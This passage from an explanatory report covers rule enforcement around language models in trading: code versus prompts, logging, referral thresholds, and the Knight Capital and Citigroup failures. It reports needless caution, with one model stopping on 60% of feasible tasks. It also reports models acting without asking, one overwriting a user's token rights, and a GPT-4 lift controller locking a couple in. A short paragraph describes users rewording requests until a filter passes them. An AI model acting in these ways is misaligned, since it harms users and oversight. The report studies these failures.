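The fifth keeps the system from passing an order that the model never checked. If the model's server is down when the trader sends her order, the system has found no violation, and careless code could treat that as a pass.

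### How the designs compare in tests

Handschuh and colleagues' main experiment used made-up intake interviews with between 4 and 96 questions, and rules for what should follow from the answers. In the hybrid, the rules determined each question and the decision, while one model phrased the questions and another judged whether the replies answered them. For comparison, a model received all the rules in its prompt and applied them itself. The hybrid follows a different pattern, "Rules Steer the Model", so the results bear only indirectly on the two patterns above.

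The hybrid decided all 770 of its runs correctly. The model alone got at least 58 of 60 runs right at each interview length up to 48 questions, but only 39 of 60 at 64 questions and 31 of 60 at 96. Of its 50 errors at the two longest lengths, 45 were unsafe rather than overcautious. The model probably did worse in longer interviews because it had to track more rules at once, whereas each model call in the hybrid remained a small task however long the interview was.

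Weaker models gained more from the hybrid. The same model with its step-by-step reasoning turned off got 10 of 30 conversations right alone and 30 of 30 in the hybrid. Among six models that can run on local machines, one with 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) was good enough for single decisions in the hybrid, but no model with up to 70 billion was good enough alone.

Code also helps when an answer has to be complete. Given a portfolio of 100 agreements, a model working alone at a low-effort setting answered questions about single cases correctly but failed to produce an exact list in all six attempts. When the model extracted the facts once and coded rules compiled the lists, the combination answered all ten test questions correctly. The extraction cost 43.6 cents, while the model alone cost 1.2 cents per question, so the combination becomes cheaper after about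 36 questions if answering from the extracted facts costs nothing.

In other tests the model did as well or better by itself. In a review of five clean documents, it was right in all 12 runs, cost 0.28 cents compared with 0.72 for the hybrid, and took a third of the time. A small open model extracted 60% of values correctly alone but only 45% in the hybrid, because it quoted poorly and the strict quotation rule threw out correct answers. The hybrid was also no cheaper in the long interviews.

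The researchers fixed their designs and criteria before running these studies, which makes the numbers more credible. But they tested their own rule engine, mostly on synthetic cases and with one family of models. They report only one demonstration run of "Model Proposes, Rules Dispose", the pattern closest to a trading control, and don't report how much it adds. The length at which the model alone starts to fail will presumably rise as models improve.

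Our trader has only three rules, far below that length, so accuracy in applying them gives her little reason to prefer code. Her better reasons are that code keeps the limit the same on a bad day, whatever she types, and lets her check afterwards how the system reached each verdict.

### Reading is a kind of prediction

The main objection is that putting the rules in code only moves the prediction to an earlier step, because the model still has to predict what the text means.

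One of Handschuh and colleagues' own tests supports the objection. They simulated 14 callers to a medical telephone line and compared how well the two designs judged the urgency of each call. The model alone was right in 274 of 280 runs. The hybrid was right in only 243, because its model misread some of the callers' answers and the hybrid then applied its rules to those misreadings. After the researchers corrected the fault, the hybrid was right in 278 of 280 runs, but these were the same cases in which they had found the fault. Its score of 199 out of 200 on new callers is better evidence, and was about the same as the score of the model alone.

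If R is the rule, r is what a message says and r̂ is the system's reading of it, then the system's verdict is R(r̂) and the correct verdict is R(r). If the code for R is right, the verdict is wrong only when the system misreads the message *and* the mistake moves the order across the limit. Reading 5,000 shares as 50,000 doesn't change the verdict, because the system blocks both. Reading them as 500 makes the order appear to be worth $30,000, so it passes. Near the limit, a small misreading can change the verdict. An order for 4,100 shares at $60 is worth $246,000 and should pass, but if the model reads the price as $61, the system calculates a value of $250,100 and blocks the order.

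The errors differ between the two designs as follows:

| Source of error | Rules in the prompt | Rules in code, model reads |
|---|---|---|
| The model misreads the order | Possible | Possible, but the stored reading shows it |
| The model forgets a rule or miscalculates | Possible | Removed |
| A message argues for an exception | May change the verdict | Cannot change the rule, but may distort the reading |
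| The code doesn't match the written rule | Does not arise | Possible |
| The rule is a bad one | Possible | Possible |

A later section covers whether models give in to such arguments. The fourth row is a new risk that comes from using code. A bug in the code will affect every similar order until someone finds it.

Small error rates can also add up. If a message has four fields and the model reads each correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, about 4% of messages will contain a misreading. When violations are rare, most blocks may be mistakes. Suppose PolicyGuard's error rates held for 10,000 messages, of which 100 broke the policy. It would correctly block about 97 of those and wrongly block 3% of the other 9,900, or 297. About three out of four blocks would then be wrong, and users might well start to treat every block as a mistake.

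Still, unlike Friday's share price, the meaning of a message already exists when the system predicts it, and somebody can usually confirm it. This difference matters for safety. The system can show the trader "buy 5,000 shares at no more than $60" and ask if that is what she meant, but nobody can tell her on Thursday whether the share will rise. *Hybrid AI Patterns* describes this kind of read-back as the main safeguard when a model translates a person's question into a formal request.

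This advantage disappears when the person who could confirm the reading wants the order to go through, or when the rule requires a judgement. A trader under a rule against "reckless" orders won't volunteer that hers is reckless. The system then has to judge the order without confirmation, as a forecaster does, but no later event will settle whether it was right, as one eventually does for a forecast.

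### What to put in the log

A log entry should let someone who wasn't there work out what happened and check it. For Thursday's order, it could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Input | The trader's message, word for word, with the time |
| Reading | Buy, 5,000 shares, $60, with the version of the model and its instructions |
| Other facts | Account down 0.3% on the day |
| Rule version | Version 4, in force since Sunday |
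| Verdict | Blocked under rule 1, because $300,000 is above $250,000 |
| Override | None requested |
| Outcome | No trade. After 20 minutes, a new order for 4,000 shares, which passed |

With these fields, anyone can replay the decision by running the stored reading and facts through version 4 of the rules, which should produce the same block. Replay has to use the stored reading because a model may answer differently the second time, or its maker may have withdrawn that version of the model. Handschuh and colleagues' engine therefore stores every model answer and reuses it when the same request comes up again, so a whole run can take place without the model.

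Replay helps locate faults. If the message contains 5,000 and the reading has 500, the model made the mistake. If the reading is right and the verdict is wrong, the fault is in the code or in the other facts. The trader can also use old entries to test changes. Before raising her limit to $350,000, she could run last year's orders through the new rule and look at each one that would now pass. Before changing models, she could have the new one read the old messages and compare its readings with those in the log.

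All this assumes that the log records the step that determined the verdict. Handschuh and colleagues examined a system from a programming contest in which a function outside the rules changed the model's answers before the rules received them. The function turned some "unclear" answers into "yes" or "no", and recorded a "yes" when the model was unreachable. The only sign of these changes was a note in a text field, and a replay would have reproduced the altered answers.

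The log should also record people's actions. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that records of inputs, outputs and model versions are not enough, because many serious failures come from how people delegate to a system and oversee it. If a colleague approves 40 overrides in ten minutes, each entry may look fine by itself. A reader can see the problem only if the log also shows how long she spent on each request and what information she was shown.

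A log can't contain the result of a trade that never took place. Suppose the share falls to $54 by Friday. The block saved about $6,000, which is $6 on each of 1,000 shares, rather than $30,000 on the full 5,000, because the trader bought the other 4,000 after the block. Even that is a guess, because with the larger holding she might have sold earlier or bought more as the price fell. Shares at least have a market price that one can look up later. There may be nothing comparable when a system blocks a payment to a supplier or a message to a customer.

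The test for exceptions in the previous section depends on what share of blocked requests are sound, but the rule's owner can't work that out from the log, which records outcomes only for actions that went ahead. Overrides provide some evidence, but it is biased because reviewers let through the requests that look best. A firm can learn more by running a new rule silently for a few weeks, recording what it would have blocked while every order goes through, though this would be a poor way to test a rule meant to prevent mistakes that could ruin the firm.

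### The record-keeping duty in the EU AI Act

*Article 12*, the central logging provision of the European Union's AI Act, requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, but it doesn't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I.

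The Act is fairly vague about what the log must contain. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the log must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its release and oversee its operation. Only remote biometric identification has a specific minimum list: the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. The article does not expressly require a rule version or a stored reading. According to activemind.legal's *Article 19*, providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise, while financial institutions keep them as part of their records under financial services law.

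Some rule enforcers will fall outside the Act. It covers only systems that meet its definition of AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025). The law firm Orrick, in *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025), says the definition should not cover systems that carry out operations automatically under rules "defined solely by natural persons". A plain check of $300,000 against $250,000 fits that description.

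But a system isn't outside the law just because it uses rules. Reed Smith's *European Commission publishes guidelines on the definition of an AI system* explains that the guidelines count systems that reason from encoded knowledge as AI, and exclude those that only execute predefined operations. The 2026 regulation also lists expert systems among the AI types for the bodies that will assess high-risk systems. If a language model reads the trader's messages, her enforcer probably counts as AI. Article 12 would require it to keep logs only if its use were also high-risk, and Annex III doesn't list trading controls as such.

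Firms that want to prepare lack finished technical standards. In June 2026, *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that the international standard on AI logging had reached its final draft and that its European counterpart was still out for comment. The European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), dates from May. A firm that followed an official European standard would be legally presumed to comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updates, only one such standard for the Act had appeared by late October, and it concerned quality management.

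## What should the system do with an ambiguous input?

A system that can only answer "block" or "pass" has to guess when an input is unclear. Referring the input to a person avoids the guess, but it takes time and only helps if that person can settle the question. Who can settle it depends on what is unclear.

### A missing fact, a vague rule or two rules in conflict

Suppose the trader types only "add some more". She hasn't specified which share she means, how many she wants or what she will pay. She can supply these missing facts, so the system should ask her for them.

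Suppose she answers that she wants 1,000 more shares of the chip maker at no more than $60, on a day when the account is down 2.3%. Rule 2 forbids any new position after a 2% loss, but she already owns the stock. The rule is vague about whether adding to a holding counts as a new position, so no further fact about the order can settle the question. She wrote the rule, but on a bad day she is the wrong person to ask. It would be better for the system to block the order until the weekend, when she can clarify the rule, or to ask a colleague.

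Finally, suppose she has another rule that put options must always cover at least half of her shares, and they currently cover less. "Add some more" now refers to the options. The new rule requires the purchase, but rule 2 forbids it. Applying the strictest verdict worked for Thursday's order, but it doesn't help here because blocking the purchase also breaks a rule. She has to decide beforehand which rule takes priority.

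Rules written for AI systems have the same problems. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) found contradictions and ambiguous passages in OpenAI's document on how its models should behave.

### When a referral is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that the system's best verdict is right, W the cost of a wrong verdict and C the cost of a referral. Deciding costs (1 − p) × W on average, and referring costs C. The system should therefore decide when

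(1 − p) × W < C, which is the same as p > 1 − C / W

If a wrong decision costs $100 and a referral costs $8, the system should decide only when it is at least 92% confident. At exactly 92%, deciding also costs $8 on average. This is Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow described for pattern recognition systems in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970).

Here is what three policies might cost for a batch of 1,000 orders, if the reviewer always decides correctly:

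| Policy | Cost of referrals | Errors on the rest | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide all 1,000 | $0 | 60, costing $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Refer the 150 least certain | $1,200 | 17, costing $1,700 | $2,900 |
| Refer the 350 least certain | $2,800 | 7, costing $700 | $3,500 |

The first 150 referrals cost $1,200 and prevent 43 errors, which would have cost $4,300. The next 200 cost $1,600 and prevent only 10 errors, which would have cost $1,000. The system was right about 95% of those 200 orders, and Chow's rule would have let it decide them. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a trade-off between accuracy and coverage, the share of cases that the system decides itself. In the second row, coverage falls to 85% and accuracy on the cases it decides rises from 94% to 98%.

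Real reviewers make mistakes too. If the reviewer is wrong 3% of the time, each referral costs another $3 on average, and the threshold falls to 89%.

The two kinds of error may also have different costs. Suppose a missed violation costs $400, a false block costs $100 and a referral still costs $8. The system should pass an order only if the chance that it breaks a rule is below 2%, block it if the chance is above 92%, and refer everything in between.

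### Confidence has to match accuracy

Chow's rule uses the true probability that a verdict is correct, but the system only has an estimate. The estimates are *calibrated* if they match how often the system is right, so that about 92% of the verdicts it gives with 92% confidence are correct. If the system reports 95% confidence in a group of verdicts but only 85% are correct, it decides those cases at an average cost of $15 each when it could have referred them for $8. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors.

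Not every error in a model's confidence matters, though, because the system only has to determine which side of the threshold a case is on (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, 2020). A model that reports 99% confidence when the true probability is 95% is overconfident, but with a threshold of 92% it still makes the right choice.

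Most tests of language models can encourage overconfidence. They give a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a wild guess has a better expected score than abstaining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that tests state in their instructions how confident a model should be before it answers, which would bring them closer to Chow's rule.

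A confidence score can also fail on an unfamiliar input. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish *ambiguity rejection*, for cases where the system can't tell which answer is right, from *novelty rejection*, for cases unlike anything in its training data. Many common classifiers give information only about the first. If the trader orders a type of contract that the system has never seen, it may confidently treat the contract as an ordinary share. A list of the contracts it can handle would be a better safeguard than its confidence score.

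### Checking evidence instead

Unlike Chow's rule, which relies on confidence, the hybrid designs of Handschuh and colleagues rely on evidence that the rules can check. In these designs, a condition can be true, false or unknown. Unless the designers declare otherwise, a missing fact counts as unknown, and so does its negation. The system therefore can't conclude that an order is below the limit just because nobody has said that it is above.

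These three values also determine when the system should ask a question. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) combines verdicts using a logic developed by the mathematician Stephen Kleene. For each rule, "violated" counts as 1, "unsure" as ½ and "not violated" as 0, and the highest number is the overall verdict. Suppose that, after a 2.3% loss, the trader wants to buy a stock she doesn't own but hasn't said how many shares. Rule 1 gives ½ because the order's value is unknown, but rule 2 gives 1, so the system should block the order without asking about its size. If rule 2 gave 0, the verdict would depend on the size, so the system should ask.

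Chow's rule is still useful when the system checks evidence, because checks make mistakes too. The threshold can apply to the check's measured accuracy instead of the model's confidence score. If the system accepts only readings whose numbers appear in the message, and 990 of the last 1,000 accepted readings were right, the check is accurate enough for a 92% threshold, at least while new messages resemble the old ones. As an extra precaution, the system could send an order to a reviewer when the model's confidence is low, but high confidence would never make up for missing evidence.

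Evidence is most useful when a fact is missing. It can't settle what a vague rule means. For example, no quotation from a trader's message can show whether adding to a holding counts as a "new position".

### Do language models ask when they should?

In 2025, AI models often answered questions when they should have abstained. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One question gives a dog's prescription as 5 mg per kilogram and asks for the dose without giving the dog's weight. Larger models were hardly better at declining to answer than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, and sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. Careful instructions helped but didn't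 solve the problem.

Models often fail to ask for clarification even when they can recognise that an input is ambiguous. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten older models on questions with several possible meanings. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When given only the question, they asked for clarification at most about 5% of the time. Adding a separate step to check for ambiguity isn't an easy fix, because the models also called many clear questions ambiguous.

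For a rule enforcer, tests in which the model can act are more informative. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models office tasks and told them to ask for clarification when a request was ambiguous. One task was to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email when there were two emails with that subject. Across the 45 ambiguous tasks, the models changed something before asking in 38.8% of runs, ranging from 20% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 62% for DeepSeek V3.2. They did worst when the ambiguous item belonged to a thread or a recurring series.

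Some newer models do much better. *NFTBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 15 models managed non-fungible tokens, which are digital records of ownership, on a test blockchain. Depending on the case, the model had to carry out the request, declare it impossible or ask a question. GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5 each handled 8 of the 10 artificial tasks that required a question, while ten of the other models handled 3 or fewer. In one failure, Haiku 5.5 gave someone the right to use a token without checking for an existing rental, which overwrote another user's rights.

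NFTBench also measured needless caution. On feasible tasks built from real contracts, Mistral Small 4 stopped or asked a question 60% of the time, compared with 7% for GPT-6.1 Sol. The best model therefore usually asked when necessary and acted when the request was clear. However, the 80% figure is only a rough estimate because so few tasks required a question.

A firm that checks thousands of messages a day may prefer a cheaper model, but these results suggest that it shouldn't rely on one to notice missing information. The trader doesn't need the model to do this, because Rule 3 requires every order to have a size and a price, and ordinary code can look for empty fields. The model might still fill a field with a guess, such as 5,000 shares because her last order was for 5,000. Checking that the number appears in her message would catch this.

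### When readers disagree about the rule

Vague rules are harder to detect, because each reader may think the meaning is obvious. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GPT-4 running a lift under Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The First Law forbids a robot to let humans come to harm through inaction. When told that the city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus, the model locked a couple in the lift for their own safety.

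To measure such ambiguity, He and colleagues asked five models whether real chatbot conversations complied with 56 rules adapted from the written principles for Anthropic's Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one disagreed in over 85%. Rewriting the rules reduced disagreement. Telling all the models to use the same method of interpretation, such as reading the rule narrowly, generally did too, although the best method depended on the rule.

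Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, propose a score that also counts readers who can't make up their minds. Each reader gives a number from 0 (the rule forbids the case) to 1 (the rule permits it). If x̄ is the average, the ambiguity of the rule in that case is

4 × x̄ × (1 − x̄)

The score is 0 if everyone is certain and agrees, and 1 if the average is ½. An average of ½ can mean that half the readers confidently say yes and half confidently say no, or that every reader is undecided. The score can therefore be split into disagreement between readers and each reader's own uncertainty. The trader could test rule 2 on Sunday by asking a few colleagues to apply it to 20 old orders. If they disagree about orders that add to a holding, she knows which words to change.

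A model's verdict can also depend on how many rules it checks at once. Liao and colleagues gave six models 500 conversations and 57 rules based on OpenAI's specification, and compared each model's verdict on a whole set of rules with its verdicts on the same rules one at a time. The results conflicted in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations with two rules and 40% to 80% with all 57, almost always because the model was more lenient when checking the whole set. One model, for example, flagged advice to a parent to try melatonin for a ten-year-old as breaking a rule against giving regulated advice, but found no violation when it checked all the rules together. Making the models go through the rules one by one in a single answer reduced the conflicts for three models and increased them for two.

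This seems to favour checking each rule separately and combining the verdicts in code, though separate verdicts aren't necessarily more accurate, since one rule can legitimately affect the meaning of another. False alarms also add up. If each of 57 checks had an independent 1% chance of wrongly finding a violation, about 44% of harmless inputs would fail at least one.

Better drafting can't remove all ambiguity. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) quotes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's point that rules of interpretation also use general terms, so they need interpretation too. A system that enforces rules will therefore always need somewhere to send cases that the rule writers didn't foresee.

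### What referrals cost

The most obvious drawback of asking the user to clarify is delay. Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, tested GPT-5.4 on ambiguous questions with a simulated user. Telling it to ask when something was unclear reduced its wrong assumptions from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation, but the average conversation grew from 1.9 to 4.2 turns. Many of the extra questions were irrelevant or repeated earlier ones. With more specific instructions about when and how to ask, 39% of conversations had none of these faults, compared with 32% with no instructions and 25% with the simple instruction to ask. The price may move while the trader answers, and in medicine delay can harm patients, as discussed in a later section.

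People may also reword a request until it gets through. The best version of the PolicyGuard filter missed 3.5% of violations. If each rewording had an independent 3.5% chance of passing, someone who tried 20 times would have about a 50% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and people may improve their chances by learning from each refusal. The system should therefore link new attempts to earlier ones and send the series to a reviewer after, say, the third attempt.

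Reviewers can also become overloaded. At five minutes each, 150 referrals take 12.5 hours. If one person receives that many every day, she must either fall behind or spend less time on each, so a referral no longer costs $8. If delays raise the cost to $20, Chow's threshold falls from 92% to 80%, and the system should decide more of the doubtful cases itself, even though it will make more errors. It may be cheaper to fix the rule. If 60 of the 150 referrals are about the words "new position", clarifying one sentence could eliminate all 60.

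Finally, the burden may fall more heavily on some groups than others. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), which trains models to ask better questions, warns that its method relies on annotators' views of what is ambiguous, so the models may treat groups unequally if they phrase things differently. The overall referral rate can hide this. For example, if a system refers 40% of messages from the sixth of users who write in a second language and 10% of everyone else's, the overall rate is 15%. A firm should compare referral rates and waiting times between groups, and check how many of each group's referred requests turn out to be fine.

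### What a rejection message should contain

A good rejection message lets the sender correct a mistake without having to guess what the system wants. For "add some more", it could be:

> We have not sent your order. We understood this as a request to buy more shares, but found no share name, number of shares or highest price. Rule 3 (version 4) requires a size and a price. You can send a complete order or, if we have misunderstood you, ask the reviewer on duty to look at request 218.

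The message describes what happened to the order, how the system interpreted it, which rule applied and what would resolve the problem. It also requests all the missing facts at once, which avoids several rounds of questions. Handschuh and colleagues' software has a function that lists the evidence needed to settle an open question, so a program can write this request from the rules.

The message shouldn't suggest an answer, such as "Did you mean 4,000 shares?", because a trader in a hurry may simply agree. The system should check her reply against all the rules again, since the price and the day's loss may have changed.

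If the rule is vague or two rules conflict, the system should tell the trader so and name the person who will decide, instead of asking her for more details about the order. Some senders should get less information than others. The trader already knows her limits, but telling a sender exactly which detail caused a sanctions filter to stop a payment would help a criminal disguise the next one. In that case, the reviewer can get the full explanation, while the sender gets a reference number and a way to appeal.

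## What do risk controls in financial trading show?

Banks and brokers already use software much like our trader's to stop orders that break a numerical limit, as United States and European Union law requires. These controls don't need AI, but they show how rule enforcement works on millions of orders, and regulators have published detailed accounts of two cases in which it failed.

### From the trader to the exchange

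At a large firm, an order usually passes through several programs. The trader enters it in an order management system. An algorithm may then split this *parent order* into many smaller *child orders* and choose when to send each one, and a router passes them to the exchanges. There are six main controls along the way (the numbers are only illustrations):

| Control | What it does | Example | Where it acts |
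|---|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Blocks orders priced too far from the market | With a share at $40 and a 5% collar, blocks a purchase at $44 | Before the order leaves the firm, and again at the exchange |
| Maximum order value | Blocks orders worth too much | More than $250,000 | As above |
| Maximum order volume | Blocks orders for too many shares | More than 10,000 shares | As above |
| Message limit | Caps the number of new orders, changes and cancellations | 100 a second | Between the firm and the exchange |
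| Execution throttle | Turns off a trading strategy after a set number of runs, until a designated person turns it on again | 50 runs | At the algorithm |
| Kill switch | Cancels every order that hasn't traded yet | All orders from one algorithm | On orders already at the exchange |

The limits on value and volume overlap, but each catches some orders that the other misses. An order for 200,000 shares at 50 cents is worth only $100,000, yet it could be more than the market trades in a day. Unlike the value limit, the volume limit also doesn't need a correct price. A kill switch works only on orders that are still waiting, so it can't undo a trade.

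In the EU, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually known as RTS 6, requires firms that trade by algorithm to have all six. A firm may still submit an order that its controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the override and a designated person must authorise it. Exchanges must also run their own price collars and limits on value and volume, as the FCA's *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls* sets out for Britain.

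The American rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), is less specific about methods. Brokers must reject orders with an erroneous price or size, apparent duplicates, and any order that would take a customer or the broker past a total credit or capital limit set in advance. The total limit matters because many small orders can together do great damage even if each one passes every other check. The broker must keep its financial controls under its own "direct and exclusive control" and review them every year, and its chief executive must certify them.

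### Knight Capital

This is roughly what happened at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how the firm installed new code on its router before 1 August 2012. A technician forgot to copy the code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked.

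The eighth server still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function had counted the shares traded and stopped when the parent order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere and didn't retest the function. The new software reused the signal that had once switched this function on. When customers' orders arrived with that signal, the eighth server kept sending child orders regardless of how many shares had already traded.

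In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left holding about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing about $3.15 billion of others it had sold but didn't own. It lost over $460 million.

The trades averaged only about 100 shares each, so a limit on the size of single orders would probably have let nearly all of them through. According to the SEC, Knight needed a control after the router, such as one that compared the orders leaving it with those that had entered. The only thing that would have stopped the orders was a counter inside the faulty program.

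Knight had a $2 million limit on the total position in the account that received the unwanted shares, but it hadn't linked the limit to the software that sent orders. The positions came to more than 3,000 times the limit. Staff had to watch a screen that showed the positions but not the limits, gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

People didn't make up for the missing block. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails that named the old function, but staff didn't usually read messages of this type. Then, while trying to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, which activated the old function there too. Knight had no clear procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. (It settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.)

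### Citigroup

Citigroup's London desk had hard blocks that worked, but none of them checked the total value of a group of orders. On 2 May 2022, a trader there wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The trader typed 58 million into the field for share index units instead of the field for dollars, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the British regulator of large banks. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the basket came to $444 billion across 349 stocks.

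The trader checked the size in a field that normally multiplied the units by the index price. The price feed was down, so the software used −1 as the price and the field showed −58 million, which looked right.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which 65 were hard blocks and the rest soft. Only 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The FCA says the trader could choose "Cancel all" or "Override soft warnings", and picked the override without reading the whole list. Another pop-up showed that the remaining orders were worth about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

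The orders went to an algorithm that would spread the sales over the day. About 15 minutes after entering the basket, the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled what was left. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares. An index of European shares had fallen just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. The bank lost $48 million, and the two regulators later fined it about £62 million in total.

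They give slightly different figures for what the controls stopped. The PRA reports that orders worth $196 billion reached Citigroup's electronic trading system, which implies that $248 billion didn't. In a press release, the FCA (2024) put the amount blocked at $255 billion and the amount sent to the algorithm at $189 billion. A breakdown in the FCA's notice shows that they were counting at different stages:

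| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as the trader entered it | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks in the order management system | 58 | $248 billion |
| Sent to the trading system | 291 | $196 billion |
| Rejected by the trading system on arrival | 7 | $7 billion |
| Accepted by the algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |

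The FCA's $255 billion includes the seven orders that the trading system rejected because of missing data and closed markets. (Subtraction would give $26 billion in the last row. The $1.4 billion already sold may explain the gap.)

The main hard block applied to each stock separately, with a limit of $2 billion. The average order in the basket was worth about $1.3 billion, so most orders passed. Citigroup's New York desk had also had a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, which stood at $4 billion in 2022. The same block in London would have cancelled the whole basket, even though its limit was almost 70 times the amount the trader meant to sell. So a very loose limit, which will rarely stop a sound order, can still prevent a disaster.

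London did have a soft block on the total, set at $100 million. It also needed the missing market data, so the system showed only a warning, at the bottom of the list, that it couldn't find the value. The system treated an unknown fact as harmless, a mistake that Handschuh and colleagues' designs are meant to prevent. A safer system would have refused any basket whose value it couldn't calculate.

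The later safeguards depended on people, and they did little better than Knight's. A desk that was covering for absent colleagues didn't escalate 284 alerts about large orders. A second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, and the team's e-mail arrived 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled. (Why people disregard warnings is a subject for a later section.)

Some of Citigroup's limits had also weakened over time. In March 2020, because the pandemic had made markets volatile, staff raised the price move that would suspend trading in a stock from 5% to 15%. Nobody reviewed the change until after the incident, when the bank restored the 5% limit within days. The PRA also found that traders on another desk had changed a maximum value 985 times in 14 months without the approval that the bank's policy required. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, has reported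 similar lapses, including firms with no procedure to make sure that limits return to their old level after a temporary change.

### What ESMA now expects

Citigroup's orders traded in 13 countries, including Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden. After the 2022 flash crash in the Nordic markets, European regulators reviewed firms' controls, which led to the 2026 briefing by ESMA, the EU's markets regulator. The briefing isn't binding, but it explains how ESMA interprets binding rules.

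ESMA reads RTS 6 as requiring hard blocks, which the trading desk cannot release or avoid by splitting an order. ESMA also strongly recommends soft blocks, and expects firms to keep a running total of the child orders an algorithm sends, in case it gets stuck in a loop. At Knight, a check like this could have stopped the eighth server as soon as it had sent orders for more shares than the customers ordered.

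According to the briefing, traders, risk managers and compliance staff should set the limits together, and someone independent of the trader has to monitor the trading. The head of the trader's own desk isn't independent enough, and an IT department doesn't have the power to challenge a trader. Firms should test the controls before using them, and again after any incident that suggests a fault. They should also count how often each control is triggered.

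Neither RTS 6 nor the directive behind it specifically addresses AI, but ESMA asks firms to consider the risks of trading signals from AI, including generative AI, when they design their limits. It regards retraining a model as a change that may need new tests, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large, untested one. Firms should cover AI in their yearly self-assessment and be able to explain how it affects their algorithms' decisions. Orders from a language model still face the same kinds of limits as orders from a simple formula.

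ESMA considers it good practice, where feasible, to update limits during the day as market conditions change. This could prevent many false blocks in a volatile market, but it is harder to reconcile with the Citigroup case, where the move from 5% to 15% was also a response to volatility. Adjustable limits should have a fixed maximum, and any increase should expire automatically.

### Investors who bind themselves

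In these cases, a firm was trying to constrain its staff and software. A stop-loss order is closer to a commitment device in the strict sense, because an investor chooses the price at which software will sell her own shares. It may help with the *disposition effect*, people's tendency to sell investments that have gained value more readily than those that have lost it.

*The Causal Effect of Stop-Loss and Take-Gain Orders on the Disposition Effect* (Fischbacher, Hoffmann and Schudy, 2017) tested this in a laboratory, where 72 participants traded six assets. In each round, the price of an asset rose by 6% or fell by 5%. The chance of a rise differed between assets but never changed, and participants didn't know what it was. A falling price therefore suggested that an asset had a low chance of rising, so participants had little reason to hold on to assets that had lost value.

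One group could trade only by hand. A second group also chose an upper and a lower price for each asset, and software sold the asset when it reached either. A third group chose prices in the same way, but received only a reminder. The researchers measured

disposition effect = share of gains realised − share of losses realised

where each share is the number of units sold divided by the number of chances to sell them. The 2016 working paper by Fischbacher and colleagues gives these averages:

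| Group | Gains realised | Losses realised | Disposition effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading by hand | 14.1% | 5.9% | 0.082 |
| Automatic sale | 14.6% | 25.2% | −0.106 |
| Reminder | 13.8% | 5.0% | 0.088 |

With automatic sales, people realised losses about four times as often, while the reminder had no significant effect. This happened even though the sales weren't binding, since participants could change their limits in every round or buy an asset back at once for the same price. The software changed the default, so people had to act to keep a losing asset, whereas the group with reminders had to act to sell it.

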